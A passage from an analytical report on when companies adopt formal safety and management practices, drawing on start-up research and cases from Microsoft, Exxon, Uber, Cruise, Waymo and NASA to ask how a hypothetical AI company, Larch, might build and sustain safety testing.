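The other measures of success gave mixed results. Changing the model had no significant effect on a company's chance of going public. Among the 42 companies that went public after the interviews, the market value of those that had changed their model grew about 5% a month more slowly. Hannan and colleagues compound this to a nearly sixfold gap after three years, but their equation implies that gaps shrink slightly each month, which reduces it to between threefold and fourfold. That gap is still very large, and it comes from a small number of technology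 stocks during the dot-com boom and bust.

They also point out that no company founded on the commitment model failed. There were only 11, and at the average failure rate, all 11 would survive by luck about one time in nine.

The more serious doubt is whether changing the model caused the failures. A company in trouble may change how it treats its staff and then fail because of the original trouble. The researchers measured the change before they began counting failures, but the trouble could have come before both. Apart from industry, revenue and age, which they controlled for, they found little that predicted which companies would change. Investors also valued changed and unchanged companies about equally on their first day of trading, which would be odd if the changed ones had an obvious weakness. This evidence makes a hidden cause less likely, but the researchers admit it does not rule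 one out.

They also looked for cases in which the benefits of a better model outweighed the drawbacks of adopting it. They found none they trusted, apart from an apparent benefit to companies that dropped the star model before going public. The sample was so small that they could easily have missed a real benefit for certain kinds of company.

### Why changing the model was costly

Employees who join a company on certain terms may leave when the terms change. The 2001 study tested this with data on staff turnover from 101 of the companies between 1991 and 1995. In its simplest analysis, turnover depends on how many of the three parts of the model had changed:

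√(annual turnover in %) = 2.59 + 0.66 × (parts changed)

The formula gives turnover of about 7% a year with no change, 11% with one part changed, 15% with two and 21% with all three. The full increase is therefore 14 percentage points. Baron and colleagues reported only 3.9 because they squared the added amount on its own, instead of squaring the totals and then subtracting. The effect was somewhat smaller, but still clear, after they allowed for other influences, such as the company's size and age.

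The people who left seem to have been mostly long-serving staff. For each part of the model that had changed, the share of employees with at least five years' service was nearly five percentage points lower, and the share who had joined in the past six months was about five points higher. These differences held among companies with similar recent turnover, so higher turnover alone doesn't explain them. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody recorded who left. In a smaller group of 54 companies, higher turnover went with slower revenue growth.

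Together these findings suggest that when a company changes the terms on which people joined, the people who know it best leave and its growth suffers. But companies may instead have rewritten their models because staff were already leaving, and the researchers couldn't date the changes precisely enough to rule this out. Nobody they interviewed described rewriting a model for this reason, and several people complained that a change of culture had been divisive.

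A company like Larch may lose staff if it becomes more formal. Companies that were bureaucracies from the start had low turnover, despite Silicon Valley's supposed dislike of rules. One founder wrote an employee handbook as her first task as chief executive and set up systems suited to a far larger company. She kept her staff, perhaps because nobody who joined could have expected anything else. But turnover tended to rise at companies that became bureaucracies later. The increase was modest at those that had followed the engineering model or fitted no model, and much larger at the one that had followed the star model.

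Only five companies in the turnover data had begun as bureaucracies, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But it is the closest the project comes to showing that the same procedures are less disruptive to introduce at the founding than later. The labour market probably widened the difference, because unhappy engineers in 1990s Silicon Valley could easily find another job.

### Budgets first

Research on management systems in start-ups gives more support to a common order of adoption. Davila and Foster (2007), in *Management control systems in early-stage startup companies*, studied 78 start-ups and 46 systems, which they grouped into eight categories. Early on, more companies adopted financial planning systems than any other category, followed by personnel planning and strategic planning. Companies usually adopted systems for evaluating financial results later.

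Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Smart Startups Don't Wait to Set Up Accounting Systems* (2005) reports findings from an earlier stage of the work. On average, companies introduced an operating budget about a year and a half after founding, and a cash budget soon after. Financial monitoring took three years or more, and systems for controlling product development, partnerships and marketing came later.

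As with software practices, some of this order comes from prerequisites, such as having a budget before measuring departures from it. The rest could easily come from differences in urgency. A start-up without a cash budget may run out of money, whereas one without a formal product development process can operate for years if its engineers talk to each other. The dates are also averages, so they do not establish that most companies followed this sequence.

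Companies with more employees, venture capital or operations abroad adopted systems faster. Growth seems to have led to more systems and systems to more growth, but Foster says that he and Davila "can't prove" which caused which. Venture capitalists had reason to want budgets early, since the company could waste their money. Chief executives who had introduced fewer systems also had shorter tenures. Investors may have replaced founders who would not formalize the company, but a chief executive who leaves early also has less time to introduce systems.

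Experience was another influence. Companies often acquired a system by hiring someone who already knew how to run it, and they tended to adopt budgets and monitoring soon after a finance chief arrived. Davila and Foster (2005), in *Management accounting systems adoption decisions*, found that top managers' style helped to explain which companies adopted these systems, along with scale and the expected costs and benefits. Research summarized in IESE Insight's *Manager's background improves control system performance* also found that companies adopted control systems earlier when the systems fitted a manager's experience.

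These results are compatible with the Stanford project's. Growth and investors push most start-ups toward formal systems, and toward some before others. The people in charge affect how quickly a company responds and which systems it favours. Start-ups therefore adopt these systems in a partial order rather than one fixed sequence of stages.

This order is not encouraging for product safety, because safety tests before a release would belong to product development, one of the last areas in which these start-ups introduced formal controls. Investors who insist on a budget in the second year may have no similar reason to insist on safety tests, particularly if the people harmed would be others.

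### From personnel files to safety

None of these start-up studies measured safety practices, so how they apply to Larch depends on whether a given practice is more like a budget or an employment model. Hiring ten testers who write reports is much like hiring a finance chief. The engineers' jobs stay the same, and the Stanford results give little reason to expect many of them to leave. But if the testers can stop a release, a formal procedure has replaced the judgement of colleagues, and Larch has changed part of its employment model. The safety practices that could restrain a company are therefore the most likely to cause the problems that Hannan and colleagues found.

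Little research directly examines safety in new businesses. The most relevant study, *How new businesses get their start in workplace health and safety* (Robson, 2026), reports a survey of 351 Ontario businesses that had employees and had registered an average of two years earlier. The survey asked about nine basic actions, such as making safety rules or training all employees. By the study's measure, 36% of the businesses had not begun to manage safety, although nearly half of the sample regularly exposed workers to hazards such as heavy lifting or chemicals.

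Robson considered ten possible influences together, including past inspections and industry. Only the owner's or manager's knowledge of safety and confidence about managing it clearly predicted whether a business had started. Each additional point on a three-point scale of knowledge was associated with a 48% higher share of businesses that had started. The number of full-time employees and the time since registration made no significant difference, even when each was considered alone.

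The finding on time agrees with the Stanford project, in which age by itself had little effect. The finding on headcount doesn't, but more than four fifths of the Ontario businesses had five employees or fewer, so they had hardly begun to grow. I think the result for knowledge is consistent with imprinting, because owners most often named previous work experience as a helpful source of information about safety. But the result may also be partly circular, because writing a safety policy makes people more knowledgeable and confident about safety, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. It also can't show whether the businesses that started early will still be ahead in ten years, and nobody seems to have followed start-ups for long enough to find out.

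Such a study would need to begin at the founding, because differences in survival rates can distort the results. *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (Rosbach, 2020) describes research in which companies with injury claims were, in some cases, more than 50% more likely to survive than safer ones. Suppose 100 start-ups open, half of them careful about safety and half careless, and 20 of the careful ones and 30 of the careless ones survive for ten years. A researcher who samples the survivors will find that 60% are careless and may conclude that companies become careless as they age, even though none of them changed.

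Hannan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by following companies after the interviews, but their sample still left out those that had failed before 1994. Their measures of success are also poor indicators of safety. If safe companies are less likely to survive, a founder's careless habits could persist because they are profitable, and a company that gave them up might do worse in business while harming fewer people.

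The Institute for Work & Health, where Robson works, also searched for programmes that help small or new businesses manage safety. Its *IWH study reveals gaps in health and safety knowledge about new businesses* (2026) reports that the search found 24, only one of which was specifically for new businesses. Public health officials in Boston had spent six years teaching nail salons about chemical fumes, with limited success. They then required new salons to install proper ventilation before opening, which worked better. Those salons avoided the problem that Larch faces because they had never operated profitably without ventilation.

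## Have companies that shipped first caught up in other industries?

Nobody seems to have followed a large group of late adopters for decades, so most of the evidence comes from a few famous companies. Microsoft and Exxon improved a good deal after public disasters, but both later had serious failures that their new practices did not prevent. Uber and Cruise began reforms after their driverless cars had killed or injured a pedestrian, but both companies' self-driving programmes ended before anyone could tell whether the reforms would last.

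### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Windows ran on most of the world's personal computers before Microsoft had a standard process for making it secure. In 2000 and 2001, the malicious programs "I Love You", Code Red and Nimda spread among its customers. According to Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy*, these attacks led Bill Gates to write to the whole company on January 15, 2002. When staff had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, he wrote, "we need to choose security". Redmondmag's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002) described this as a significant reversal for the company.

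Trustworthy Computing was also Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought it was more likely to succeed than the first two, partly because it came from the company's top leadership. In February, the Windows division stopped developing its next server product, planning to resume after a month (Cherry, 2002, *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*). Programmers took security training and searched the existing code for flaws.

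Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, reported that the effort involved 8,500 engineers and cost more than $100 million in six months. That is roughly $12,000 per engineer, and about a third of 1% of Microsoft's annual revenue at the time. The $100 million doesn't include any sales Microsoft lost because the product came out later.

The capability trap is driven by competition between feature work and code review for the same hours, and the halt suspended that competition for the month. Everyone in the division had stopped adding features on the same date, so nobody could fall behind a colleague by reviewing old code.

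Microsoft then turned the emergency work into a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), written by two Microsoft employees, describes how it works. At the start of a project, a central security team assigns the developers an adviser. During design, the developers build a "threat model", which lists what the software has to protect, how an attacker could reach it, and what will stop the attacker. While writing the code, they scan it for common errors, feed it malformed data to see whether it breaks, and review it by hand. Once the software is nearly finished, the whole development team spends a period working only on security. The central team then does a Final Security Review, two to six months before the software is complete.

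Microsoft adopted these steps in a different order from the one a project now follows. The first company-wide security work came late in development because Windows had already reached that stage when Gates wrote his memo. Lipner and Howard call this "a historical accident", though they came to think the timing was good. The final review followed in late 2002 and early 2003. According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, senior leaders authorized the full process about two years after the memo. By March 2005 it was becoming mandatory for most of the company's software, with yearly training and measurements for each team.

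This history fits the staged account fairly well. Improvised work came first, then a standard process, then measurement, much as in SEI's software model. Microsoft also had a central security team well before 2002, so it did not start from nothing.

### What the flaw counts show

Microsoft issues a security bulletin to announce one or more related flaws and provide a fix. The first two rows below come from Microsoft and the third from eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*.

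| What was counted | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or important bulletins in the first 320 days, Windows 2000 Server and then Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Bulletins for SQL Server 2000 in the 15 months before and after an update | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Bulletins for Windows 2000, and then under the new process | 62 | 24 | 61% |

In an interview published by Microsoft, Howard said Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important flaws in its first year.

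Luck can't easily explain falls of this size. Even in the smallest sample, SQL Server, a split of 13 to 3 or better would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred. But SQL Server might have improved without the new process, because people find and fix the easiest flaws in an old product first. Microsoft also decided what deserved a bulletin, and it had to rate the Windows 2000 flaws afterward because it had no formal rating system when that product came out.

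Some of the improvement came from switching features off. In two years, Microsoft issued only one bulletin for the web server in Windows Server 2003, and it was for a component that customers had to install themselves. Switching features off protected customers, but it doesn't show that the code was better. Lipner and Howard found the results encouraging but thought it was "premature" to draw firm conclusions.

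These figures compare Microsoft with its own past, so they don't show whether it had caught up with other software companies or whether its practices were adequate for products that so many people relied on.

### The lapse

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), traced the attack to a stolen signing key. When somebody logs in to an email account, the provider issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge passes.

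The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. The company had been replacing its keys by hand, but it stopped that year after a large cloud outage and never finished the automatic system meant to replace that process. Nothing went visibly wrong for two years. Then the State Department noticed the intrusion through an activity log that Microsoft charged extra for. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

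The Board, a group of government officials and outside experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It quoted the Gates memo and said the company had "drifted away from this ethos".

According to the Board, Microsoft had fallen behind on both measures of catching up. It lacked controls that other cloud companies had. After a wave of attacks in 2009, Google rebuilt its system to record as many of its passes as possible and to replace keys automatically where it could. The Board also judged Microsoft's decisions too weak for the threat it faced and the billion customers who depended on it.

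Drift may be only part of the explanation. The 2002 reform was mainly about finding flaws in software before its release, whereas replacing keys is a daily task in running a service. Microsoft could have kept every practice it learned in 2002 and still been unprepared for the different hazards of running a service. But the flaw that let a consumer key open government accounts looks like something a threat model should have caught, so some of the old practices had probably weakened too.

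### A second reform

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, five months after the State Department reported the breach. Two months later it disclosed that Russian hackers had also been reading sensitive company email. In May 2024, the month after the Board published its report, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to "Do security" if they had to choose between it and another priority, almost the same instruction Gates had given in 2002.

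The second effort was far larger than the first. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put it at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. The month planned in 2002 comes to about 700 years of work. But Microsoft did not stop developing its main products this time, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*. The Board had advised it to consider putting new features second until security had substantially improved.

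According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the initiative's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. There were 28 objectives in April 2025, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). If there are still 28, the other ten have made less progress.

Many of the individual figures are impressive. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login checks now cover 99.97% of user-device pairs, and that the company has closed public access to more than 732,000 resources and removed 1.4 million unused apps. The last two figures also show how much had piled up. But all three measure coverage, and the 2023 attackers needed only one key. A better measure of the outcome would be how often intruders get in and how long they stay, but an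 outsider can't count intrusions that nobody has found.

The known incidents are less encouraging. In July 2025, three months after a favourable progress report, Microsoft accused three Chinese groups of hacking its SharePoint software, according to Bloomberg's *SharePoint Hacks Turn Up Heat on Microsoft's Cyber Overhaul* (2025). Senator Ron Wyden blamed insecure Microsoft software for a ransomware attack on the Ascension hospital group and accused the company of "negligent cybersecurity", according to his office's *Wyden Calls for FTC Investigation of Microsoft*.

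Uren (2026) thinks the second reform is already over, as he writes in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*. The Trump administration has disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board, and in February 2026 Nadella replaced the head of security with an executive he praised mostly for building and selling products. Uren relies heavily on the wording of one announcement, and the July figures suggest that the work has continued. His evidence from earlier years is more persuasive. Microsoft hired a respected security chief in 2021, but managers resisted his proposals, and on Uren's account security became a real priority only after the Board's report.

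### Exxon after the Valdez

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, lists a tired and overworked crew among the causes. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up. After a court forgave most of the criminal fine, Exxon also owed just over $1 billion in fines, restitution and civil settlements with the federal and state governments. Private lawsuits cost it hundreds of millions more.

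By the time of the spill, Exxon had been in business for more than a century, and it already trained its staff and tracked its accidents. Rex Tillerson (2010), then chief executive of ExxonMobil, told the commission that the company had lacked a comprehensive system. It introduced one, the Operations Integrity Management System (OIMS), in 1992, three years after the spill.

OIMS has 11 elements, including facility design, emergency planning and accident investigation. Tillerson considers the first and last the most important. The first makes managers responsible for safety, which counts for a significant part of their evaluations. The last requires regular audits by teams that include people from other regions and departments, who take what they learn back to their own sites. Staff record near misses as well as injuries. Another element, "management of change", requires someone to look for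 new risks whenever the company changes its equipment or operations, and to take charge of dealing with them. Contractors have to follow the system too.

According to Tillerson, the system came first and the culture followed. Once the procedures had become part of everyday work, he said, employees began to improve them instead of just complying. Hudson's ladder predicts this order. But Tillerson was speaking 18 years later, as head of the company, to a commission that was looking for a good example.

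The commission called the improvements "impressive", but ExxonMobil had reported them itself. The company said that none of its marine vessels had a spill between 2006 and 2009, and that injuries causing lost working time were at their lowest rate ever. It also cited a top score from a ratings firm, but the score was for corporate governance, not safety.

Injury rates are also a poor guide to disasters. BP reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, and its offshore record in the Gulf of Mexico was reportedly excellent until the Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010.

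Better evidence comes from the federal regulator's list of accidents in the Gulf in which oil or gas flowed out of control. The commission reprints all 79 from 1996 to 2009. BP appears five times, under its own name or as BP Amoco, and Chevron four times. Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil do not appear, although one entry has no company name. This evidence favours ExxonMobil and does not depend on the company's own reports. But the list doesn't give the number of wells each company drilled, so a company that drilled little would look safe. Shell, long a leader in the Gulf, appears only once, so a company could have a good record without OIMS.

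Michigan Public (2010) similarly reported that Exxon's safety record was better than most of its peers' but "not above reproach". By then, Exxon had probably caught up with other oil companies and perhaps overtaken most of them.

### Two explosions under the same system

Exxon's safety practices may still have fallen short of the hazards at its own plants. On September 25, 1998, six years after Exxon introduced OIMS, an explosion at its subsidiary's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and injured eight. Pumps had stopped, and without the usual flow of warm oil, a steel vessel became cold enough to ice over. When workers let hot oil back in, the brittle steel cracked. The explosion cut off gas to much of the state of Victoria. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience, in *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, puts the cost at about 1.3 billion Australian dollars.

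A Royal Commission found that the operating manual did not explain what to do if the oil stopped flowing or give safe temperatures for the vessel. The workers at the scene had more than 200 years of combined experience at Longford, yet none recognized the danger. Exxon's system required good manuals, training and regular assessments. An outside team had assessed the plant about six months earlier, but the problem remained.

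The second explosion came in February 2015 at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, while workers were preparing to repair an idling unit. It scattered dust up to a mile away and cost the state's drivers an estimated $2.4 billion in higher petrol prices, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reported in 2017. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the refinery had set no safe operating limits for the unit and no rules for when to shut it down. It also relied on safeguards that nobody could verify and had let a critical one deteriorate.

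The two accidents happened 17 years apart on different continents, but in both, the plant was in an unusual condition and lacked the written limits that should have guided the workers. This is partly a case of decoupling, because these sites did not fully carry out head office's policy. The accidents show that a company can have a widely admired system for decades and still leave a known type of gap in some of its plants. Two accidents in a company of this size can't show that OIMS failed overall, and there might have been more without it.

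### Driverless cars

Uber began testing driverless cars on public roads in 2016. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software finally recognized the emergency, it waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless braking. Uber had also switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

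Uber was relying on the person behind the wheel, who was watching a television show on a phone. Until the previous autumn, each test car had carried two people. The NTSB blamed the operator first, but also Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators and its inadequate safety culture. At the time of the crash, the programme had no safety division, no safety manager and no formal safety plan. In the previous 18 months, its cars had been in 37 crashes and minor incidents while driving themselves, though in most of these another vehicle ran into the Uber car.

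Uber stopped its road tests for nine months. It put a second person back in each car, removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking switched on and began to build a safety management system. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before impact. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problems. In December 2020, Uber handed the programme over to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in the combined company, so nobody can know whether the reforms would have lasted if Uber's testing had returned to its earlier pace.

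Cruise, which General Motors controlled, got further. In August 2023 it won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and state officials asked it to halve its fleet. On October 2, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

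California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the first meetings with regulators, but that nobody mentioned it aloud in those meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise took all its cars off the road, replaced its top managers and appointed its first chief safety officer. It had resumed only limited testing by December 2024, when General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi service.

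Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, is the usual example of a company that did things in a better order. In 2013 it let employees use cars that drove themselves on motorways, provided they watched the road. Reuters reported in 2017 that videos showed them putting on make-up and playing with their phones, and that one fell asleep. The company gave up on products that needed an ordinary driver to stay alert, though it kept using trained test drivers. So years before the Tempe crash, and without hurting anyone, it had learned how quickly people stop paying attention.

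Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November 2026. This comes closer to measuring adequacy than anything available for Microsoft or Exxon, because it compares the hazard with a standard outside the industry. But Waymo did the analysis itself, and 270 million miles is too few to show much about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have only about three in that distance.

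Waymo's practices have also fallen short when it moved into new conditions, even though its early start had given it more experience finding hazards. It began offering freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of its record comes from city streets. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways because several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then suspended freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, according to Fortune. Carscoops reported the same month that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on one day, one of them for a fault it could not yet fix.

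### The companies that nobody remembers

These cases are a poor sample of late adopters. People tell the stories of Microsoft and Exxon because both companies survived and changed. Suppose that 100 companies ship first and later have a serious accident. Twenty reform and stay in business, 50 close or are sold within five years, and 30 carry on much as before. Business schools write about all 20 that reformed, while journalists expose only five of the 30 that didn't. Among the published cases of surviving companies, 80% reformed, but the true figure is 40% of the survivors and 20% of all the companies.

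Self-driving programmes like Cruise's and Uber's are hard to classify. They didn't survive long enough to count as lasting laggards, and their reforms had barely started, so it would be unfair to call them failed reformers. Some of Uber's engineers and methods moved to Aurora and may have become safer there.

The bias may also run in the other direction, because a company that shipped first, noticed the danger and quietly built the right practices before anyone was hurt would never become a case study. Ten years later, it would be hard to tell from one that had adopted those practices early.

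Comparisons that start with a disaster are also misleading because part of any recovery is just a return to normal. The Valdez spill was the largest in US waters up to that time, so Exxon's next few years would almost certainly have looked better even if it had changed nothing. Microsoft's 2002 reform likewise followed an unusually bad run of attacks.

Many of these stories also come from the companies themselves. ExxonMobil's *Management systems, standards and controls* presents the Valdez spill as a "turning point" that led to OIMS. Hopkins (2003) found that the parties to the Longford inquiry chose which causes to emphasize partly out of self-interest. A company explaining its own recovery has a similar motive, and will tend to credit its management system rather than new laws, better equipment or luck.

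### What the recoveries had in common

One way to learn more from such a small sample is to check whether the cases that ended early lacked the features found in the recoveries.

| | Microsoft | Exxon | Uber | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible loss | Attacks on customers, 2000–2001 | Oil spill, 1989 | Pedestrian killed, 2018 | Pedestrian dragged, 2023 |
| Halt | A planned month for Windows | No general halt | Nine months | Months, after losing its permits |
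| Time to a standard system | About three years | Three years | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| Source of money | Profits from its products | Profits from its products | Parent company, at a loss | Parent company, at a loss |
| Later history | Major intrusion, 2023 | Explosions, 1998 and 2015 | Given up, 2020 | Closed, 2024 |

All four companies suffered a visible loss, which is partly why they are well known. A loss can still help a reform survive the dip in output, because after an oil spill on the evening news, managers no longer have to imagine the danger.

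A halt was neither necessary nor sufficient for catching up on safety. Exxon improved without stopping its business, while the self-driving programs at Uber and Cruise stopped for longer than Microsoft did and did not survive. A halt probably matters most when the pace of new releases crowds out safety work, as it did at Microsoft. At an oil company, much of the danger comes from old equipment that has to keep running.

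The power to block a release is harder to assess. Microsoft required a review by people outside the product team, which changed how Windows Server 2003 shipped. But Lipner and Howard describe the review as a way to inform top management rather than a simple pass or fail, so it could delay a release only if executives were willing to wait. Reviewers also have to know what to look for. Exxon's assessors at Longford were independent of the plant, but after their review it still had no instructions for handling the failure that destroyed it.

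The clearest difference between the recoveries and the closures is financial. Uber and General Motors had plenty of money, but they were spending it on programmes that had never made a profit, and an accident gave them a reason to stop. Microsoft and Exxon could pay for three years of reform because customers kept buying their products. With only four cases, this could be a coincidence, and Microsoft and Exxon both lapsed later despite their profits. But if Larch depends on investors to cover its losses, it may not get the three years that Microsoft and Exxon needed.

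## Why do safety practices decay after reform?

Hudson expects companies to slip back to lower levels of his model, even though lapses like Microsoft's and Exxon's should be rare in a staged model, where a company should keep any level it reaches. He says in Flight Safety Australia that managers often cut back safety work after good results, especially at companies between the calculative level and the proactive level above it. He calls this "a reversion" because managers who act only after something goes wrong are behaving as they would at the reactive level, which is below both.

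On this account, managers who stayed alert could prevent the slide. Two other accounts suggest that it can happen even when nobody relaxes.

### How a warning becomes normal

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how NASA came to accept the faults that destroyed two space shuttles, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. It begins when a part behaves in a way its design does not allow. Engineers acknowledge the possible danger, study it and conclude that the shuttle can tolerate the damage. Managers formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. When it returns safely, the flight becomes evidence that this kind of damage is acceptable. The next time, engineers compare the damage with what they accepted before rather than with the original design.

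Suppose Larch intended its model never to explain how to make a poison, but in tests before one release, the model does so in 10 of 10,000 attempts. The staff decide that users are unlikely to come across these explanations and release the model. Nothing bad happens. The next version gives 12 explanations, which seems close enough to 10. If Larch accepts 20% more with each release, it will accept 62 by the tenth release after the first, although nobody approved a sixfold increase.

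Several things hide the change. A few clean flights often follow a bad one, so a repair seems to have worked. An unusually bad result may come from conditions that seem unlikely to recur. Damage that turns up on most flights starts to look normal. Senior managers can't easily correct the mistake because they depend on the engineers' analysis, which gets shorter at each stage of review. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", though nobody has to conceal anything or break a rule, and an auditor who checked Larch's paperwork would find every review complete.

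### Drift under pressure

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen describes a decline in which people depart from the rules, often for sensible reasons. He pictures work as movement within a space with three edges. Beyond the first the company goes bankrupt, beyond the second the staff have more work than they can accept, and beyond the third there are accidents. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers encourage the cheaper ones and workers prefer the easier ones, so over time the work drifts away from the first two edges and toward the third.

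People would probably stop if they could see the third edge, but hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, and weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose Larch produces one dangerous fault a year and has three independent checks that each catch 90% of such faults. With all three checks, a fault reaches the public about once in 1,000 years. If one team drops a check to save time, a fault gets through about once in 100 years. If another team drops a second check, one gets through about once in 10 years. Both teams save time immediately, and years may pass before anything goes wrong.

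Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people had planned the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable. Each was trying to be efficient, and none could see how their decisions would combine with the others'.

A safety campaign can move work back from the limits of safe operation, but only while the campaign lasts, because the pressure to make work cheaper and easier never stops. Wider safety margins may not help much either, since people adapt to them. Rasmussen prefers showing people where the limits are and letting them practise working near them.

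Rasmussen's evidence comes from court reports on disasters such as Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl. Drift that somebody noticed and corrected would not have led to a court case, so these reports can't show how often drift ends in disaster. The computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift. This shows that the forces he describes would be enough to cause it, but not that they usually do.

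### From Challenger to Columbia

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had blown past a rubber O-ring meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. NASA stopped flying shuttles for 32 months. It redesigned the joint, began recording faults so that trends would show, included engineers in every stage of its pre-launch reviews and gave astronauts a part in the final launch decision. It also moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters and set up a safety office there.

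On February 1, 2003, *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing about 82 seconds after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the decisions that led to the two accidents.

| | *Challenger*'s O-rings | *Columbia*'s foam |
|---|---|---|
| Strong warning | Hot gas reached the backup seal after a cold launch in January 1985 | A large piece of foam damaged a booster in October 2002 |
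| Official response | NASA closed the problem in its tracking system the month before the launch | NASA gave the strike a lower rating than earlier ones |
| Permanent repair | Under way while flights continued | Deadline moved until after *Columbia*'s flight |
| What worried engineers asked for | A delay | Pictures of the wing |
| What managers wanted first | Proof that launching was unsafe | Proof that the pictures were essential |
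| Safety staff | Nobody invited them to the key discussion | They attended, listened and agreed |

By 2003, much of the reform had disappeared. The shuttle budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and the programme's workforce, including contractors, had fallen by 42% between 1993 and 2002. NASA had moved control of the programme to headquarters after *Challenger*, but the number of people working on it there fell from 205 to 12. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that schedule pressure, a "silent" safety programme and too little concern about unexpected faults "had returned".

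One of the reforms after *Challenger* made foam strikes easier to ignore. NASA began to label familiar faults "in-family" so that staff could concentrate on unfamiliar ones, and foam strikes were familiar. The engineers who worried about the O-rings had documented their growing concern, but the board found no similar record for the foam.

The long run of safe flights also made people confident. The shuttle flew 87 times between the two accidents without a loss, and in September 2001 a NASA official testified that the risk had fallen more than fivefold. The safe flights could not establish such a drop. In 1989, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had estimated a 1% to 3% chance of losing a shuttle on each flight. At 2%, 87 safe flights in a row would happen by luck about one time in six.

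Decay is only part of the reason the reforms failed. As Vaughan points out, the commission that investigated *Challenger* mostly blamed managers and procedures, and did not address the politicians who set NASA's budget. NASA also never gave its new safety office the direct authority that the commission had recommended. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA made other changes and later undid them, but Vaughan thinks it is impossible to know how much of this was due to forgetting. Budget cuts imposed from outside also undermined the reforms.

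Vaughan worked on the board's staff and, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote the chapter that compares the accidents, so the board's report is not independent support for her theory. The cuts in money and staff are documented, however, whether or not her theory is right.

NASA's old habits may have returned because of budget pressure rather than lock-in. Before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA promised more than its budget allowed, and the same pressure could have led a new agency with no such habits to take the same shortcuts.

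### BP's injury rates

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP set up and paid for an outside panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. The panel found serious weaknesses at all five of BP's U.S. refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

BP watched its injury rates, which had fallen significantly. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel found that BP mistook this for a sign that its dangerous processes were under control. The U.S. Department of Energy (2007) made the same criticism and added that BP's management system did not ensure that sites complied on time with the company's own process safety standards.

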